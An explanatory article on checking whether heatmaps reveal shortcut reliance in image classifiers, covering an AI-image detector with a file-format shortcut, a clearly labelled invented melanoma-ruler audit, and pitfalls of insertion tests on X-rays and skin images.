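Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, require a heatmap to do better than maps made without using the network. They built a detector for AI-generated photographs in online product reviews. Their data contained a shortcut because the 169,751 real photographs were WebP files and the 16,776 generated ones were JPEGs.

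The first detector had a PR-AUC of 0.9999, where 1 means it ranks every generated image above every real one. Converting the generated test images to WebP lowered this to 0.7254. To repair the detector, the researchers converted the generated training images to WebP too. But the real photographs still carried traces of their own earlier conversion, and the retrained detector gave generated images in their original format a median probability of 0.0004 of being generated. A second repair, which put both classes through the same final conversion, raised PR-AUC on files in their original format from 0.68 to 0.89.

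The researchers then compared heatmaps with a random map. A heatmap passed if blurring its highest-ranked regions lowered the detector's output more than blurring randomly ranked ones, with a 95% confidence interval above zero. They used photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region, and photographs that were entirely generated:

| Detector | Maps that passed, edited photographs | Maps that passed, generated photographs |
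|---|---|---|
| After the first repair | 0 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| After the second repair | 12 of 17 | 8 of 17 |

The totals include an edge filter and a blob in the centre of the image, and neither ever passed. No version of Grad-CAM passed either.

Kuturin and colleagues attribute the zero to saturation. The detector from the first repair called 96 of the 100 edited photographs real, so its output was nearly constant and there was little for the heatmaps to explain. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, though. The same detector did respond to fully generated photographs, yet only two of 13 maps passed there, about as many as chance would produce over all 26 tests. The detector from the second repair missed 125 of 200 edited photographs, yet 12 maps passed.

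The practical lesson is to check that a corrected network still responds to its input before reading its heatmaps.

The study also shows how much of a score an edge filter can reproduce. In the edited photographs, the best heatmap, from occlusion, put 28.7% of its positive attribution in the edited region, compared with 25.2% for the edge filter and 16.8% for the random map. The edge filter therefore achieved about 70% of occlusion's lead over the random map. Processing also affected the score. Removing the weak background values from another heatmap before display raised its share in the region from 27.8% to 47.6%, without any change to the detector.

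### An invented audit

Suppose a clinic corrects a melanoma classifier that relied on rulers. The auditor takes 200 photographs of benign lesions without rulers and adds a ruler to each. She also takes 100 photographs of melanomas with rulers and removes them. For comparison, she has a reference network trained on data where rulers were equally common in both classes. All three networks classify the unedited photographs correctly. The rulers cover 4% of each image, and all the numbers are made up:

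| Measure | Before correction | After correction | Reference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in logit difference, ruler added | +2.4 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Same, shuffled ruler added | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Benign lesions that flip to melanoma, ruler added | 31% | 11% | 2% |
| Melanomas that flip to benign, ruler removed | 27% | 12% | 3% |
| Accuracy on a separate test set without rulers | 84% | 83% | 85% |
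| Artifact relevance, ruler present | 24% | 8% | 7% |
| Same region, ruler absent | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Edge filter, ruler present | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The correction succeeded by the heatmap measure, but the ruler still affects the network's output. Artifact relevance fell by two thirds, to about the reference network's level and slightly below the edge filter's. However, adding a ruler raises the logit difference by 0.9, which multiplies the predicted odds of melanoma by about 2.5. Subtracting the shuffled ruler's effect leaves 0.7, compared with 2.2 before the correction, so about a third of the effect remains. The flip rate is 11% (22 of 200 photographs, 95% confidence interval about 7% to 16%), clearly above the reference network's 2%.

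The clinic has a partly corrected network with a reassuring heatmap. The other possible combinations are in this table, where "high" and "large" mean clearly above the controls:

| | Large insertion effect | Small insertion effect |
|---|---|---|
| **High score** | The network relies on the artifact, and the heatmap shows it. | The artifact may be salient or help to cancel noise. Try other versions of it before ruling out a shortcut. |
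| **Low score** | The network probably relies on the artifact in a way the heatmap misses. First check that the edit itself isn't causing the effect. | The tests found no reliance on these versions. Check accuracy in every class, in case the network gives the same answer to everything. |

When the heatmap and a well-controlled insertion test disagree, the insertion test should decide, because it measures reliance directly.

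### Where insertion tests go wrong

If a prediction flips after someone blanks out a pacemaker, the cause may be the blank patch rather than the missing pacemaker, because the edited image may look unlike any the network was trained on. *Falcon* (2026) measured the distance between the features of sets of real and edited X-rays. Two sets of real X-rays were 4.08 apart. X-rays edited with a generator were 6.72 from the real ones, and X-rays with a region filled with zeros were 32.74 away.

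A realistic edit can still change more than intended. Image generators learn correlations from their training data, so removing a pacemaker might also make the heart look healthier, as Weng and colleagues acknowledge. When Xing and colleagues changed the direction of X-rays, a separate classifier found the original fluid status in only 73% of the edited images. That classifier also makes mistakes on real X-rays, so not all of the remaining 27% are failed edits. Experts can check edits before an audit, as radiologists did for *RoentMod* (2025), a tool that adds signs of disease to chest X-rays.

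Some edits also hide legitimate evidence. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026) discusses this problem for detectors of fake speech. A detector that gets worse after an edit that leaves the evidence in the voice intact was probably using a shortcut, but if it gets worse after someone filters out some frequencies, the filter may have removed real traces of synthesis. For detectors of AI-generated images, Kuturin and colleagues ruled out using a generator to fill regions, because it would add the traces that the detector is meant to find.

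A test also covers only the versions of the artifact inserted. In another study by Winkler's group, summarised by Physician's Weekly, a network had an AUC of 0.953 on skin images without scale bars. Four designs of scale bar reduced its specificity, the share of benign lesions it classified correctly, to between 0% and 43.9%, but only two significantly reduced AUC. The result therefore depends on both the design and the measure. A bar that raises every lesion's score by the same amount causes many false alarms but doesn't change the lesions' ranking, so AUC stays the same.

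A correction that goes too far can look like a success. Suppose a corrected network treats a ruler as evidence against melanoma, so that adding one lowers the logit difference by 1.5. Adding a ruler would then never flip a benign lesion to melanoma, so an auditor who tested only benign photographs would see a perfect result, even though the network missed melanomas next to rulers. Testing both classes and recording the sign of each change would reveal the problem.

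Testing a correction with the same kind of edit used to train it can also overstate how well it works. Xing and colleagues used a generator to change the direction of X-rays and added the edited images to the training data. Under the strongest bias, this kind of edit then flipped 11.5% of predictions, compared with 59.3% without the correction. The lower rate is close to that of an unbiased network, but the network may have learned to ignore the generator's edits specifically. A test with real X-rays from both directions would be stronger evidence.

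Finally, for some artifacts, it's hard to get two images that differ only in the artifact. A clinic can photograph a lesion with and without a ruler, but it can't do the same for a chest drain, which treats a collapsed lung and changes how the lung looks. If an editor removes only the drain, the image shows a treated lung with no sign of the treatment, and if the editor also restores the collapse, the two images differ by more than the drain. Comparing real patients with and without drains avoids artificial images, but these patients differ in other ways.

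### What the heatmap is still good for

Someone has to suspect an artifact before they can run an insertion test for it. Heatmaps can suggest candidates, especially when a clustering algorithm groups similar ones, which is how Lapuschkin and colleagues found the padding around aeroplanes. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists such clustering alongside tests that alter the input. The two work well in sequence, with clustering used to find a possible artifact and image edits used to test whether it affects the predictions. After a correction, new heatmaps can show whether attribution has moved to something else that needs testing, such as the dark corners of a photograph.

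Heatmaps can also help choose images for people to review, which is useful because averages can hide the worst cases. Kuturin and colleagues saved each test image in eight ways and recorded how much their final detector's output varied. The output for the median image varied by only 0.0001 on the probability scale, but a third of the images crossed the decision threshold in at least one version. For an artifact that occupies a specific part of the image, an auditor could sort the images by artifact relevance and test those at the top individually. She should also test a random sample, because images in which the network uses the artifact but the heatmap assigns it little relevance would be near the bottom.
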